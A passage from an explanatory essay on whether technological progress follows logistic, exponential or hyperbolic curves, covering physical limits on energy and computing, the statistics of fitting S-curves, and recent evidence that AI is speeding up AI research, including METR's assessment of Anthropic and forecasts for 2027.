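| Civilization | 5,000 years ago | Writing |

Each phase contains about six smaller logistic transitions, each roughly three times as fast as the one before. Six such steps multiply the speed by 729, close to the thousandfold difference between one phase and the next. Each transition levels off, but the sequence as a whole speeds up until it reaches an inflection point.

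LePoire's best-documented example is fundamental physics. In *Tickling the Dragon's Tail of Complexity*, he groups discoveries since the late sixteenth century into topics, each with its own logistic curve, and finds that the whole series also follows a logistic curve. The early topics, such as gravitation and mechanics, developed slowest, while relativity, quantum mechanics and nuclear physics developed fastest, in the early to middle twentieth century. This contradicts Modis's construction, in which the component curves take longest in the middle of the overall curve. There is therefore no single rule for inferring from shorter life cycles how close a series of nested logistic curves is to its ceiling.

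If the whole series of S-curves is itself logistic, half of all discoveries are still to come at its inflection point. LePoire expects progress to continue after this point, with less of the stress that rapid change causes. Physicists have yet to identify about 95% of the universe's mass and energy or to unify gravity with quantum mechanics, but their research has become more difficult and expensive.

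But the figure of one half follows from the symmetry of the curve, and nobody knows how many discoveries there are to be made. Some physicists in the late nineteenth century thought their subject was nearly complete, just before its fastest period of progress began. LePoire's scheme also gives no reason why there should be only three phases. A fourth, with a new way of processing information, could begin another round of acceleration.

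### How far away the physical limits are

LePoire suspects that available energy helps determine where the envelope flattens. He asks how far technology would have accelerated on a planet without coal and oil. But more complexity does not always require more energy, since the human brain runs on only about 20 watts.

Physics sets an upper limit on technology, but Huebner expects technology to reach economic limits first. He points out that engineers could dig a canal across the United States from the Pacific to the Atlantic, but it would never be worth the cost.

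People now use energy at a rate of about 2 × 10^13 watts. Sunlight reaches the Earth at about 1.7 × 10^17 watts, nearly 9,000 times as much. If energy use grew by 2% a year, it would match the sunlight reaching the Earth in about 460 years, and the Sun's entire output in about 1,500. Waste heat would become a serious problem much earlier. If people used 1% as much energy as the Earth receives in sunlight, and got it from other sources, the waste heat would warm the planet about as strongly as greenhouse gases do now.

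Computing is closer to its limits. Today's best AI chips perform very roughly 2 × 10^13 simple operations per joule. In *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (2023), Anson Ho, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu estimated that conventional silicon chips could eventually reach about 5 × 10^15, some 200 times as many. If efficiency doubled every two and a half years, chips would reach that limit in about 19 years. A more basic limit, which the physicist Rolf Landauer derived in 1961, is that erasing one bit at room temperature releases at least 3 × 10^-21 joules of heat.

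The table shows how much power two of Kurzweil's figures would require at these levels of efficiency, if each of his calculations is one simple operation.

| Calculations per second | Today's best chips | Best conventional silicon | One bit erased per calculation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26, all human brains | 5 × 10^12 watts | 2 × 10^10 watts | 3 × 10^5 watts |
| 10^35, computers built in 2045 | 5 × 10^21 watts | 2 × 10^19 watts | 3 × 10^14 watts |

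The best conventional silicon could match Kurzweil's estimate of the computing power of all human brains with the output of about twenty large power stations. Using that silicon for the computers he expects the world to build in 2045 would take more than 100 times the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Even if each calculation erased only one bit, those computers would use about 15 times as much energy as humanity does today. Kurzweil's forecast therefore depends on reversible computers, which avoid most erasing. Engineers have so far built only small experimental reversible circuits.

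## How data could tell the rival curves apart

The physical limits on technology are too far away to help predict when growth will slow, so the evidence has to come from growth data. The most useful test is to plot a quantity's relative growth rate against its level, because each rival curve has a different shape on this plot.

### Growth rate against level

On a plot of relative growth rate against level, an exponential is a flat line, a hyperbola is a straight line that rises in proportion to the level, and a logistic curve is a straight line that falls to zero at the ceiling. In the table, the exponential and the hyperbola both grow by 10% a year at level 5, while the two logistic curves grow by almost exactly 10% a year at their starting levels near zero.

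| Level | Exponential | Hyperbola | Logistic, ceiling 100 | Logistic, ceiling 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10% | 10% | 9.5% | 9.95% |
| 20 | 10% | 40% | 8% | 9.8% |
| 50 | 10% | 100% | 5% | 9.5% |
| 80 | 10% | 160% | 2% | 9.2% |

Plotting the growth rate against time is less reliable than plotting it against the level. In Ord's example, the monthly growth rate keeps rising by ten percentage points, so plotting it against time gives a straight rising line that a careless reader might mistake for a sign of hyperbolic growth. Plotted against the level, the same growth rate gives a curve that flattens, which never happens with a hyperbola.

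For world population, Korotayev's hyperbola would be a rising line on this plot, but the actual growth rate peaked when there were between 3 and 4 billion people, then fell to about 1.2% a year at 6.3 billion and 0.8% at 8.2 billion. Someone drawing the plot could have seen the growth rate falling by the late 1970s, even though population itself was still ahead of von Foerster's curve. A straight line through the last two points reaches zero at about 12 billion, while the UN expects a peak of 10.3 billion, so the plot gives only a rough idea of the ceiling.

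### Why early data hide the ceiling

At level 5, the growth rates of the two logistic curves in the table differ by 0.45 percentage points. If each yearly measurement of the level has an error of 1%, the growth rate calculated from two successive years has an error of about 1.4 points, three times the difference.

Averaging over many years reduces the noise, but nobody knows the starting growth rate exactly. A rate of 9.5% at level 5 fits three curves equally well: one with a ceiling of 100 and a starting rate of 10%, one with a ceiling of 1,000 and a starting rate of 9.55%, and an exponential with no ceiling. Choosing between them requires measuring how much growth slows as the level rises. Going from level 1 to level 5 takes about 16 years, in which the growth rate falls by 0.4 points with the lower ceiling and 0.04 points with the higher one. The difference is obvious at level 50, but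 by then the curve with the lower ceiling has reached its inflection point.

*Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) explains the difficulty in terms of the damping factor, the part of the equation that slows growth. In the logistic equation this is 1 - X/K, where X is the growing quantity and K is its ceiling. Early data contain plenty of information about the initial growth rate but very little about the damping. Data from after the inflection point determine the ceiling well but the initial growth rate poorly.

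The damping also need not be logistic. In one example from Sandberg and colleagues, it has no effect until the quantity reaches half its ceiling, so growth is exactly exponential until then and slows immediately afterwards. Even unlimited perfect measurements from before that point would not show where the ceiling was. Something similar could happen with a new product if enthusiasts buy it first and everyone else behaves differently. Sandberg and colleagues also simulated two epidemics in which 10% of people differed from the other 90% in immunity and incubation period. The case counts were the same for 18 days and then diverged widely.

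### How wrong estimated ceilings have been

Debecker and Modis (1994), in *Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits*, studied the most favourable case, in which the data come from a logistic curve. They made about 35,000 fits to simulated data with random errors. Their rule of thumb is that if the data cover at least half the curve and each point is accurate to within 10%, the estimated ceiling will be off by less than 20%, with 90% confidence.

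This result is respectable, but it applies only once the curve has reached its midpoint, when growth has already begun to slow. Before then the errors are much larger. Debecker and Modis (2020), in *Poorly known aspects of flattening the curve of COVID-19*, revisit the simulations that covered only the first 20% of the curve. Among those fits, lowering the estimated growth rate by 10% could double the estimated ceiling.

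The errors also tend to be underestimates. Modis (2007), in *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves*, warns that every fitting program makes the curve flatten as early and as low as the data allow, and that noisier data make this worse. He compensates by fitting the curve several times with different weights on the data and keeping the highest ceiling. Even so, his forecast for American Nobel laureates was 18% too low ten years later. He attributed this to bad luck and noted that it was within the expected error. But the four forecasts from his 2012 chapter were also too low, as one would expect if the bias remained.

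According to Sandberg and colleagues, early fits typically put the inflection point close to the date of the forecast and the ceiling at about twice the present level. As new data arrive, the estimated inflection point moves later and the estimated ceiling rises. Forecasts of "peak oil" have shifted this way for decades. In 1956 the geologist M. King Hubbert predicted that world oil production would peak between 1985 and 2000, and later forecasters kept announcing an imminent peak while production went on rising. Sandberg and colleagues suggest treating a ceiling estimated before the inflection point as a minimum, unless there is reason to think the damping sets in very early.

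A recent forecast for AI has both of these features. In *Will the Technological Singularity Come Soon?*, Jin, Ni and colleagues (2025) fitted a sum of three logistic curves to the number of notable AI systems from 1950 to 2023. The third curve, for deep learning, has its midpoint in 2024, just after the data end, and the forecast total for 2040 is about twice the 2023 total. They conclude that AI is now developing at its fastest and that the current wave will fade around 2035 to 2040 unless there is a fundamental breakthrough.

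Jin and colleagues' model fits the past better than an exponential, with an R² of 0.9996 against 0.945, but it has ten adjustable constants, while an exponential has two or three. They describe their further checks as cross-validation, but these fit S-curves to other data, such as the number of AI papers. They did not hold back any years to test whether the model could predict them. The number of notable systems also doesn't measure how capable those systems are.

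### What epidemics taught forecasters

COVID-19 let forecasters test S-curves unusually quickly. Sandberg and colleagues cite a July 2020 paper that predicted a total of 14 million infections worldwide. By September 2021 there had been at least ten times as many.

In *On the uncertainty of real-time predictions of epidemic growths*, Alberti and Faranda (2020) fitted logistic curves to infections in Chinese provinces and Italian regions. Fits to the first week or two gave a huge range of possible totals, which narrowed considerably once daily infections had peaked. They note that early fits can be very uncertain even when R² is very good. In the Italian regions, even fits to 30 days of data predicted the following days poorly.

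Castro, Ares and colleagues (2020), in *Predictability*, fitted a model that included the effect of lockdown to Spanish data up to 29 March 2020, when the growth of active cases was already slowing. The plausible futures included both a peak and continued exponential growth at a lower rate, and the estimated probability of a peak was only 26%. Cases did peak, around 18 April, but the government had tightened the lockdown on 30 March. When Castro and colleagues repeated the exercise with error-free simulated data, the forecast was still very uncertain.

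When growth slows, its rate can settle at a lower level instead of falling to zero. The growth rate of world output seems to have done this after 1973.

The bias towards low ceilings can also mislead people who study an epidemic afterwards. In their 2020 paper, Debecker and Modis fitted one S-curve to each country's cases up to the daily peak and another to nearly the whole first wave. The second curve usually had a higher ceiling, and they suggest that slowing the epidemic through lockdowns increased the final number of infections. But early fits tend to give ceilings that are too low, as Modis had warned, so the second ceiling could have been higher even if the lockdowns had no such effect.

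### The same progress on different scales

Which curve fits the data can depend on what is measured. A percentage score, for example, can never pass 100%, so it must level off however fast the underlying ability improves. Epoch AI runs a mathematics test called FrontierMath, whose hardest problems make up Tier 4. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), the best score on Tier 4 rose from about 5% in July 2025 to 97.6% on a revised version in September 2026. The score can now rise by only 2.4 points, no matter how much better AI becomes at mathematics.

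The same scores look different as odds, the share of problems solved divided by the share not solved. The odds rose from 1:19 to about 41:1, or roughly 770-fold, in 14 months. If odds grow exponentially, the percentage follows a logistic curve exactly, so this progress could correctly be called exponential or logistic, depending on the measure.

Chess is another example. Players' strength is usually given as an Elo rating, which Ord points out is the logarithm of a more basic measure based on the odds of winning. Chess programs have improved roughly linearly in Elo, and therefore exponentially in odds. The table shows a program that gains 100 Elo points a year while its opponent never improves, ignoring draws.

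| Year | Elo lead | Odds of winning | Share of games won |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 4 | 400 | 10 to 1 | 91% |
| 8 | 800 | 100 to 1 | 99% |
| 12 | 1,200 | 1,000 to 1 | 99.9% |

The Elo lead grows along a straight line, the odds grow exponentially, and the share of games won approaches a ceiling.

A measure can become infinite without anything extraordinary happening. Suppose a machine fails at 10% of its tasks and the failure rate falls by one percentage point a year. Its reliability rises steadily from 90% to 100% in ten years. The average number of tasks between failures is 100/(10 - t), which is a hyperbola. It starts at 10, reaches 20 in year 5 and 100 in year 9, and becomes infinite in year 10, when the machine stops failing. Ord calls this a coordinate singularity, a term from physics, because it disappears when the measure changes. He thinks the time horizon published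 by the AI evaluator METR, which measures how long a task AI can complete, behaves somewhat like this.

The choice of scale affects whether growth is faster than exponential, but often not whether it becomes infinite. Taking the logarithm of a quantity, for example, can turn exponential growth into linear growth, but it can't remove a singularity, because the logarithm of a number that grows without limit also grows without limit. Kurzweil and his critics disagree mostly about whether growth is faster than exponential, so they would need to agree on a scale before any data could settle the question.

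### What no finite record can settle

Ord shows that measurements over a limited range cannot confirm or rule out a singularity unless we already know the form of the growth equation. Whether growth reaches infinity depends on how the quantity behaves at every higher level, and the data cover only the levels reached so far.

Suppose a quantity starts at 1 and grows exponentially, following dX/dt = X with time in years, until it reaches a million almost 14 years later. If it then follows dX/dt = X²/1,000,000, it becomes infinite after one more year. A second quantity might grow hyperbolically up to a million and exponentially from then on. Data that stopped before the change would wrongly suggest that the first quantity stays finite and the second becomes infinite.

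Growth near the borderline is hard to classify even after it has been observed. Raising the exponent in a growth equation from 1 to 1.01 produces a singularity. Yet with that exponent, a thousandfold increase in X raises the relative growth rate by only 7%, for example from 10% to 10.7%. Few historical records are accurate enough to show such a small change.

Ord still counts a rising growth rate as evidence for explosive growth and a falling one as evidence against it, though he considers this evidence limited. He also recommends looking at whether the trend is changing and how much further the generation time could fall.

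This result matters less to Kurzweil, who expects growth to remain finite, than to anyone trying to prove that a singularity will or won't occur. Data can show whether growth sped up or slowed down over a given period, but not what it will do forever. So a forecast for the next ten or twenty years can be tested if the forecaster states it precisely enough.

### What a fair test requires

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, give a good example of how to test forecasts. They took historical costs for 53 technologies, made forecasts from various past dates using only the data available by then, and compared the forecasts with what happened. Their model assumes that costs change exponentially on average, with random shocks that accumulate over time. They used the size of the model's past errors to attach probabilities to new forecasts. For example, they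 estimated a roughly 5% chance that solar panels would cost at least as much in 2030 as in 2013.

The method would also work for logistic curves and hyperbolas, which Farmer and Lafond did not test. It is especially useful when every model is partly wrong, as all simple curves for technology are. A model with more constants can almost always match the past more closely, whether or not it predicts the future. Sandberg and colleagues quote a 1998 study by Nigel Meade and Towhidul Islam, who generated data from known curves and found that goodness of fit was a poor guide to which curve had produced the data.

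Forecasters have already tested some rival curves against data. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024), a review of the field, describes a fuel-cell comparison in which the Gompertz curve, an asymmetrical S-curve, predicted better than the logistic. In another comparison, researchers fitted several models to data from 1960 to 1998 and tested them on later years. Equations that model competition between species predicted those years more accurately than both the logistic curve and Moore's law.

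A fair test of the singularity dispute would need four things:

- The two sides choose the measure before they see the results.
- The measure has no built-in ceiling, such as 100%, and cannot become infinite merely because errors stop.
- The forecasters publish their predictions, with margins of error, and score them on data that arrive later.
- The winner is the model with the smallest error on those later data, whatever its fit to the past.

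They would also have to agree on what counts as a failure. Modis writes that a logistic forecast holds under "natural circumstances", and that an unprecedented event is a valid reason to doubt it. *Forecasting Energy Needs with Logistics* (2024) accordingly treats shale oil as a "mutation" that follows its own S-curve. This may reasonably describe what happened to American oil, but if every surprise can begin a new curve, no data could count against the logistic law.

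Some older forecasts can be roughly tested this way. Extending the long-standing trend of doubling every two years from 2011 gives 1.4 times the actual number of transistors on a large processor in 2021. The actual number was almost three times Modis's ceiling. Kurzweil's doubly exponential formula overestimated computing per dollar in 2023 by a factor of about 100. If he had kept the doubling time fixed at its value for 2000, the estimate would have been about 20 times too high.

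The plain exponential came closer than Modis's curve in the first case and closer than Kurzweil's in the second. Two series chosen after their outcomes were known are not a fair test, and the exponential also did badly on the second. But these results give no reason to assume that growth must either accelerate or level off.

### What each future predicts

Four quantities would help distinguish a slowdown from steady exponential growth and from growth that keeps accelerating. In the table, a slowdown means a falling relative growth rate. The absolute gains would also have to shrink for Korotayev's and Modis's forecasts to hold.

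Research productivity is research output per unit of input. The measure used here follows Bloom and colleagues but counts AI labour as input alongside human researchers. A fall in research productivity does not by itself show a slowdown, because research input may be growing as fast as productivity falls.

World output is the broadest measure, but using it to tell the curves apart takes a long time. Its growth rate typically varies by about one and a half percentage points from year to year, so even a ten-year average is uncertain by about half a point. In Roodman's model, one doubling of output would raise growth from 3% to about 4.4%. A decade of data would show a change of that size, but not a drop from 3% to 2.7%.

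Energy use is the least decisive of the four because better efficiency can hold it down while technology advances rapidly, and wasteful growth can push it up. Generation times could give the earliest warning, because they can change well before world output does, but companies would have to measure and publish them.

| Quantity | Slowdown | Steady exponential | Continued super-exponential growth |
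|---|---|---|---|
| Research output per unit of input | Falls faster than research input grows | Falls only as fast as research input grows | Falls more slowly than research input grows, or rises |
| World output growth | Drops below 3% a year and keeps falling | Stays near 3% a year | Rises from one decade to the next |
| Energy use | Grows by a falling percentage and may level off | Grows by a steady percentage if efficiency improves at a steady rate | Grows by a rising percentage unless efficiency improves fast enough to offset it |
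| Generation times | Get longer, or stay the same while each generation brings a smaller percentage gain | Stay the same, with the same percentage gain each time | Keep getting shorter, or each generation brings a larger percentage gain |

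## What AI progress shows so far

AI progress is the closest thing to a current test of whether technology will slow down or keep accelerating. Population growth is slowing, and if only people have new ideas, technological progress should eventually slow too. AI could make up for the resulting shortage of researchers, and it has begun to do so in AI research, where any effect would feed back fastest.

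*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) gives figures for the automation of AI research and development at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. AI wrote over 80% of the code that Anthropic approved in May 2026, up from a few per cent in January 2025. The share of the company's research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% by August.

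### When AI research would speed itself up

The usual condition comes from a fuller version of Charles Jones's equation for ideas, which Ord writes as

dA/dt = δL^λ · A^(1-β)

A is the efficiency of AI software, or how much work it gets out of a given amount of computing. L is the number of researchers and δ is how productive each one is. The other two constants describe what holds research back:

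- λ, which is at most 1, measures how well researchers work side by side. If λ is 0.5, four times as many researchers make progress only twice as fast, because they duplicate one another's work and have to coordinate.
- β, as before, measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. If β is 1, each doubling of efficiency halves the percentage gain that the same researchers make in a year.

With a fixed number of human researchers and a positive β, the relative growth rate falls as A rises. The outcome can change if AI does all the research. A company with a fixed amount of computing, C, can then run a number of AI researchers proportional to CA, because more efficient software lets the same computers run more of them. Putting CA in place of L gives

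dA/dt = δC^λ · A^(1+λ-β)

Growth is hyperbolic if the exponent is above 1, which happens when λ is greater than β. Each improvement then adds enough researchers to outweigh the increase in difficulty of the next one.

| Case | λ | β | Exponent | Relative growth rate after each doubling of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β as estimated for the US economy | 1 | 3 | -1 | Falls by 75% |
| Exact balance | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | Stays the same |
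| Slight advantage | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.2 | Rises by 15% |
| β as estimated for transistors | 1 | 0.2 | 1.8 | Rises by 74% |

A lot therefore depends on whether AI software behaves more like computer chips or like the economy as a whole.

Ord points out that this is a model of a labour explosion, because A measures only how cheaply AI can do research, not how intelligent it is. He regards it as something of a lower bound, since AI researchers could also work on making AI smarter. But the equation also overstates the speed of progress in one respect, because it treats the feedback as instantaneous and so ignores the generation time.

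### Does AI research meet the condition?

The condition λ > β is the same as λ/β > 1. Economists call λ/β the return to research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) shows that when growth is steady, this ratio equals the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort.

The growth rates of software efficiency and research effort are both uncertain. Published estimates have software efficiency improving by a factor of 3 a year for the main stage of training, and by 3.5 to 10 for the whole process of building a model. Staff at the leading companies grew by a factor of 2 to 3 a year, and the total stock of AI chips by about 3.3. If research effort and efficiency both triple each year, the return is exactly 1, the borderline. If efficiency instead improves tenfold, the return is about 2.1, so the choice between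 published estimates is enough to change the answer.

According to Chan and colleagues, Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill obtained central estimates of the return between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. If the return stayed at such levels after AI had taken over all the research, and nothing else got in the way, progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half. On a pure hyperbola, the relative growth rate rises tenfold once 90% of the time to the singularity has passed, so the curve would reach infinity two months later. Training a leading model can take three months or more, so the equation would stop working before AI companies could finish another training run of that length.

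The feedback is weaker while AI does only part of the research. Cunningham and colleagues cite studies, including a 2025 paper by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, which find that software progress doesn't sustain its own acceleration without additional feedback loops. To measure the current strength of the loop through AI, they use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI into one score. They calculate that each extra point on the index must make AI research at least 15% more productive for the acceleration to sustain itself. The figure since the launch of coding agents has been about 9%. Over ten points, productivity would rise 2.4-fold at 9% per point, compared with 4-fold at 15%.

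The 9% comes from a rough calculation based on how much faster engineers report working with AI, and Cunningham and colleagues think it has been rising. They use a strict definition of self-sustaining acceleration, which requires progress to keep speeding up even if companies stop adding staff and computers. So far, companies have been adding both very quickly.

### Loops that work only together

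AI can improve more than software. Better AI also earns money, which pays for more chips, and AI can help design the chips. Tom Davidson, Basil Halperin, Thomas Houlden and Anton Korinek worked out a general condition for such networks of feedback loops in *When does automating AI research produce explosive growth?* (2026). As Cunningham and colleagues present it, the condition uses a matrix showing how much a 1% increase in each input raises the yearly additions to every input. Growth accelerates by itself if the matrix's largest eigenvalue is above 1.

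Suppose, for example, that 1% better software raises the yearly improvement in software by 0.6% and in hardware by 0.5%, and that 1% better hardware raises the yearly improvement in hardware by 0.6% and in software by 0.5%. Neither software nor hardware could sustain an acceleration alone, because 0.6 is below 1. But if both improve by 1%, the yearly improvement in each rises by 1.1%, so their relative growth rates climb. The largest eigenvalue in this example is 1.1.

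Chan and colleagues report that Davidson and his coauthors found that fast enough automation of both software and hardware research could in principle cause an intelligence explosion, even if some tasks remained hard to automate. Including hardware makes a singularity in the equations easier to reach but slower, because factories and power stations take years to build.

### Longer and longer tasks

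The most widely used measure of AI progress over time is METR's time horizon, described in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). It is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that an AI system has a 50% chance of completing. To estimate it, METR gives the system many tasks and fits a curve showing how its chance of success falls as tasks get longer.

METR originally found that the time horizon doubled about every seven months. Later estimates are shorter:

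| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| METR's original trend | 7 months | 3.3-fold |
| Eli Lifland, April 2026 | 4.5 months | 6.3-fold |
| Daniel Kokotajlo, April 2026 | 4 months | 8-fold |
| Trend in models from 2024 and 2025 | 3.5 months | 10.8-fold |

The last row comes from an online essay, *METR Time Horizons*. Lifland and Kokotajlo gave their figures in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026). Both had previously estimated 5.5 months.

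METR put the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, at about 12 hours. OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex came out the same month and reached only six and a half hours, so single results are a poor guide to the trend. The horizon is also much shorter at higher reliability. For an 80% chance of success, Claude Opus 4.6's was 70 minutes.

This is hard to reconcile with a single logistic curve. The relative growth rate of a logistic curve falls from the start, but that of the time horizon has roughly doubled. Modis could reply that a new S-curve began, and some evidence supports this. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds a clear acceleration in several measures, apparently starting with the first reasoning models in 2024, which work through a problem in writing before they answer.

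The data don't fit a hyperbola well either. A hyperbola's doubling time halves every time the level doubles. In 2023, AI could complete only tasks that take people seconds. The time horizon has doubled many times since then, but its doubling time has roughly halved only once. The pattern looks more like a switch from one exponential to a faster one.

These results come mostly from programming and mathematics, where a computer can easily check the answer. Epoch AI warns that other kinds of work may not have sped up as much. Forecasters have also begun to rely less on the time horizon. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) complain that nobody knows what horizon an AI would need to replace human programmers, or whether any finite horizon would be enough.

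### METR's study of Anthropic

The best evidence that AI is speeding up AI research comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff worked inside Anthropic for eleven weeks, interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data. They concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

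The published part of the evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main figures:

| Analysis | Pace since October 2025, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times as fast, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Other reasonable ways to analyse the scores | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
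| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About twice, though 1.3 or 3 times would not surprise it |

Some acceleration is likely, since every figure is above 1, but estimates of its size depend heavily on the method. METR suggests two possible reasons why the result is lower when all developers are included. Anthropic's earlier models may have scored below their actual ability, which would exaggerate the improvement since then, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

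Outsiders cannot repeat the analysis because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers. The unreleased models matter a great deal because data on them rule out a reading that the public models allow. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at public models could see a single jump, when Claude Mythos appeared, and otherwise no change of pace.

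The study is also limited as evidence about the singularity because its figure of 1.9 is an average over one year. A pace that doubled in late 2025 and then stayed constant would give the same average as one that climbed all year and is still climbing, but only the second would support continued super-exponential growth.

### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. It is confident that faster growth in the computing used to train models was not the cause. But companies also use computing to run experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments used 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 and final training runs used 10%.

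Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to buy them more computing for experiments. In his formula, software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × computing^0.45. To double progress through labour alone, AI would have to make researchers 3.5 times as productive. Doubling both labour and computing would also double progress, but the doubled labour alone would raise it by only 46%, so on this account AI's share of the acceleration is below half.

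Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reaches a much larger figure for labour. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the study. The argument has three steps:

1. Overall progress comes from both better software and more training compute. If training compute grows no faster than before, software must improve two to three times as fast to double the overall pace.
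2. Software progress needs both researchers and experiments. If the two are equally important, the speed-up in labour must be the square of the speed-up in software, or four to nine times.
3. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas faster, so by now researchers may need to be working about ten times as fast.

Anthropic's employees informally report a speed-up of about twelve times, but such reports need some caution. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) finds that newer models seem to speed up software developers, whereas AI tools from early 2025 had slowed experienced developers down. However, METR no longer considers its method for measuring this reliable.

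If Cotra is right, a tenfold increase in the speed of research labour has only doubled the pace of progress. Ideas are still getting harder to find, so AI's contribution must keep growing just to maintain the new pace. That contribution has kept growing so far, and whether it continues to grow matters more for the singularity dispute than the size of today's speed-up.

### Forecasts for 2027

METR's result changed the forecasts of the AI Futures Project, known for *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), all the authors now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development substantially. They define this as AI so good at research that a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than employ the world's best ones without AI. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that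 AI will surpass top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

They used several methods:

| Method | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent rise in AI's skill at choosing experiments | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research that AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growing boost to research from each point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
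| Extend the speed-up that employees report | Mid-2028 |
| Keep only the runs of their main model that match METR's result | February 2027 |

The agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, because most of the methods rely on data from one company. The earliest date also comes from a model that, less than three months before, had given the current speed-up a chance of less than 4%, even in the version with the fastest assumptions. Keeping only the simulations that match the new data selects those with fast settings, and its authors could not establish why the model had been wrong.

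Their earlier forecasts were too optimistic about the pace of AI. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as the scenario had predicted. They later raised this figure to about 75%. By November 2026, however, they estimated from their own reading of METR's figures that AI's contribution to research was five months ahead of the scenario.

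### Did AI development peak in 2024?

Jin and colleagues fitted S-curves to the number of notable AI systems, and these suggest that AI development was fastest around 2024 and has slowed since. Their curve for the number of AI papers also has its midpoint in 2024.

Counts of systems since then can hardly test this forecast yet. Their fitted curve for the present wave gives the following numbers of new systems a year:

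| Year | New systems a year |
|---|---|
| 2024 | 96 |
| 2026 | 93 |
| 2030 | 65 |
| 2035 | 28 |
| 2040 | 10 |

The predicted fall so far is only 3%, which is far too small to notice in a list whose compilers have to judge which systems are notable. The difference should be clear by 2030.

The study's own figures suggest that its ceilings are unreliable. Jin and colleagues fitted separate curves to systems from universities, companies and collaborations between them. The ceilings for the current wave in these three groups add up to about 1,190 systems, but the ceiling they fitted to the total is about 1,665. The curve for the total also peaks later than the curves for all three groups, which should not happen because the total is their sum. The curve for companies peaks in late 2022, and the one for universities in 2017.

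The forecast has done badly as an account of capability, since the time horizon and the capabilities index both rose faster after 2024 than before. Jin and colleagues could answer that they never measured capability and that their forecast excludes fundamental breakthroughs. They regard large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT and Claude, as an extension of earlier methods rather than a new wave. They did not explain how to recognize a breakthrough in advance, so it is unclear whether reasoning models would count as one.

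### What could slow AI research down

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Mowshowitz says Anthropic removed the analysis behind this conclusion. Over a longer period, several things could become bottlenecks.

Computing may be the most serious constraint on AI progress. If the stock of AI chips kept growing 3.3-fold a year, it would be nearly 400 times as large after five years. Even if chips became four times as efficient in that time, doubling every two and a half years, they would need about 100 times as much electricity. Cunningham and colleagues expect that power, capital or the size of the economy may eventually constrain the growth of computing, on which software progress has historically depended.

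AI research might still accelerate without much more computing power. That depends on whether experiments must get larger as models do, and Chan and colleagues find the evidence mixed. If small experiments can show researchers what works, they can run many of them on a fixed stock of chips. But a million AI researchers would spend most of their time waiting for computers if only experiments close to full size are informative.

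A lack of data could also limit progress. The supply of text on the internet is on course to grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the current rate. In mathematics and programming, models can instead generate attempts and learn from the ones that succeed, but in biology they might have to wait for laboratory results.

Cunningham and colleagues also describe how acceleration can be real but temporary. Suppose that training a model involves two processes that use equal amounts of computing, and that AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI eliminated all the computing that process needs, the total would only halve. Progress would speed up sharply and then stall until AI could improve the other process too, a pattern they call a "growth spurt". A year of progress at double speed could be the beginning of an explosion or the middle of a growth spurt, and we can't tell which from the public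 data.

A bottleneck could end a spurt without imposing a ceiling, since steady exponential growth could continue at a higher level. Acceleration doesn't rule out a ceiling either. Ord thinks it plausible that rapid acceleration will come first and a plateau much later.

### From AI research to the rest of the world

Faster progress in AI does not yet amount to faster global evolution. AI might become very good at improving AI without becoming equally good at everything else, which Cunningham and colleagues call narrow acceleration. Improving software gives quicker and clearer feedback than running a hospital or building a railway, and the abilities AI needs to improve AI need not be the ones that raise economic output.

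METR's study cannot settle this, because it covers well-specified tasks and METR is unsure how far the results apply to broader abilities. Chan and colleagues say that even AI that surpassed people at every kind of thinking might not speed up technology much, because experiments, supply chains and regulation would still take time. AI could help design a vaccine quickly, but people would still have to manufacture and distribute it.

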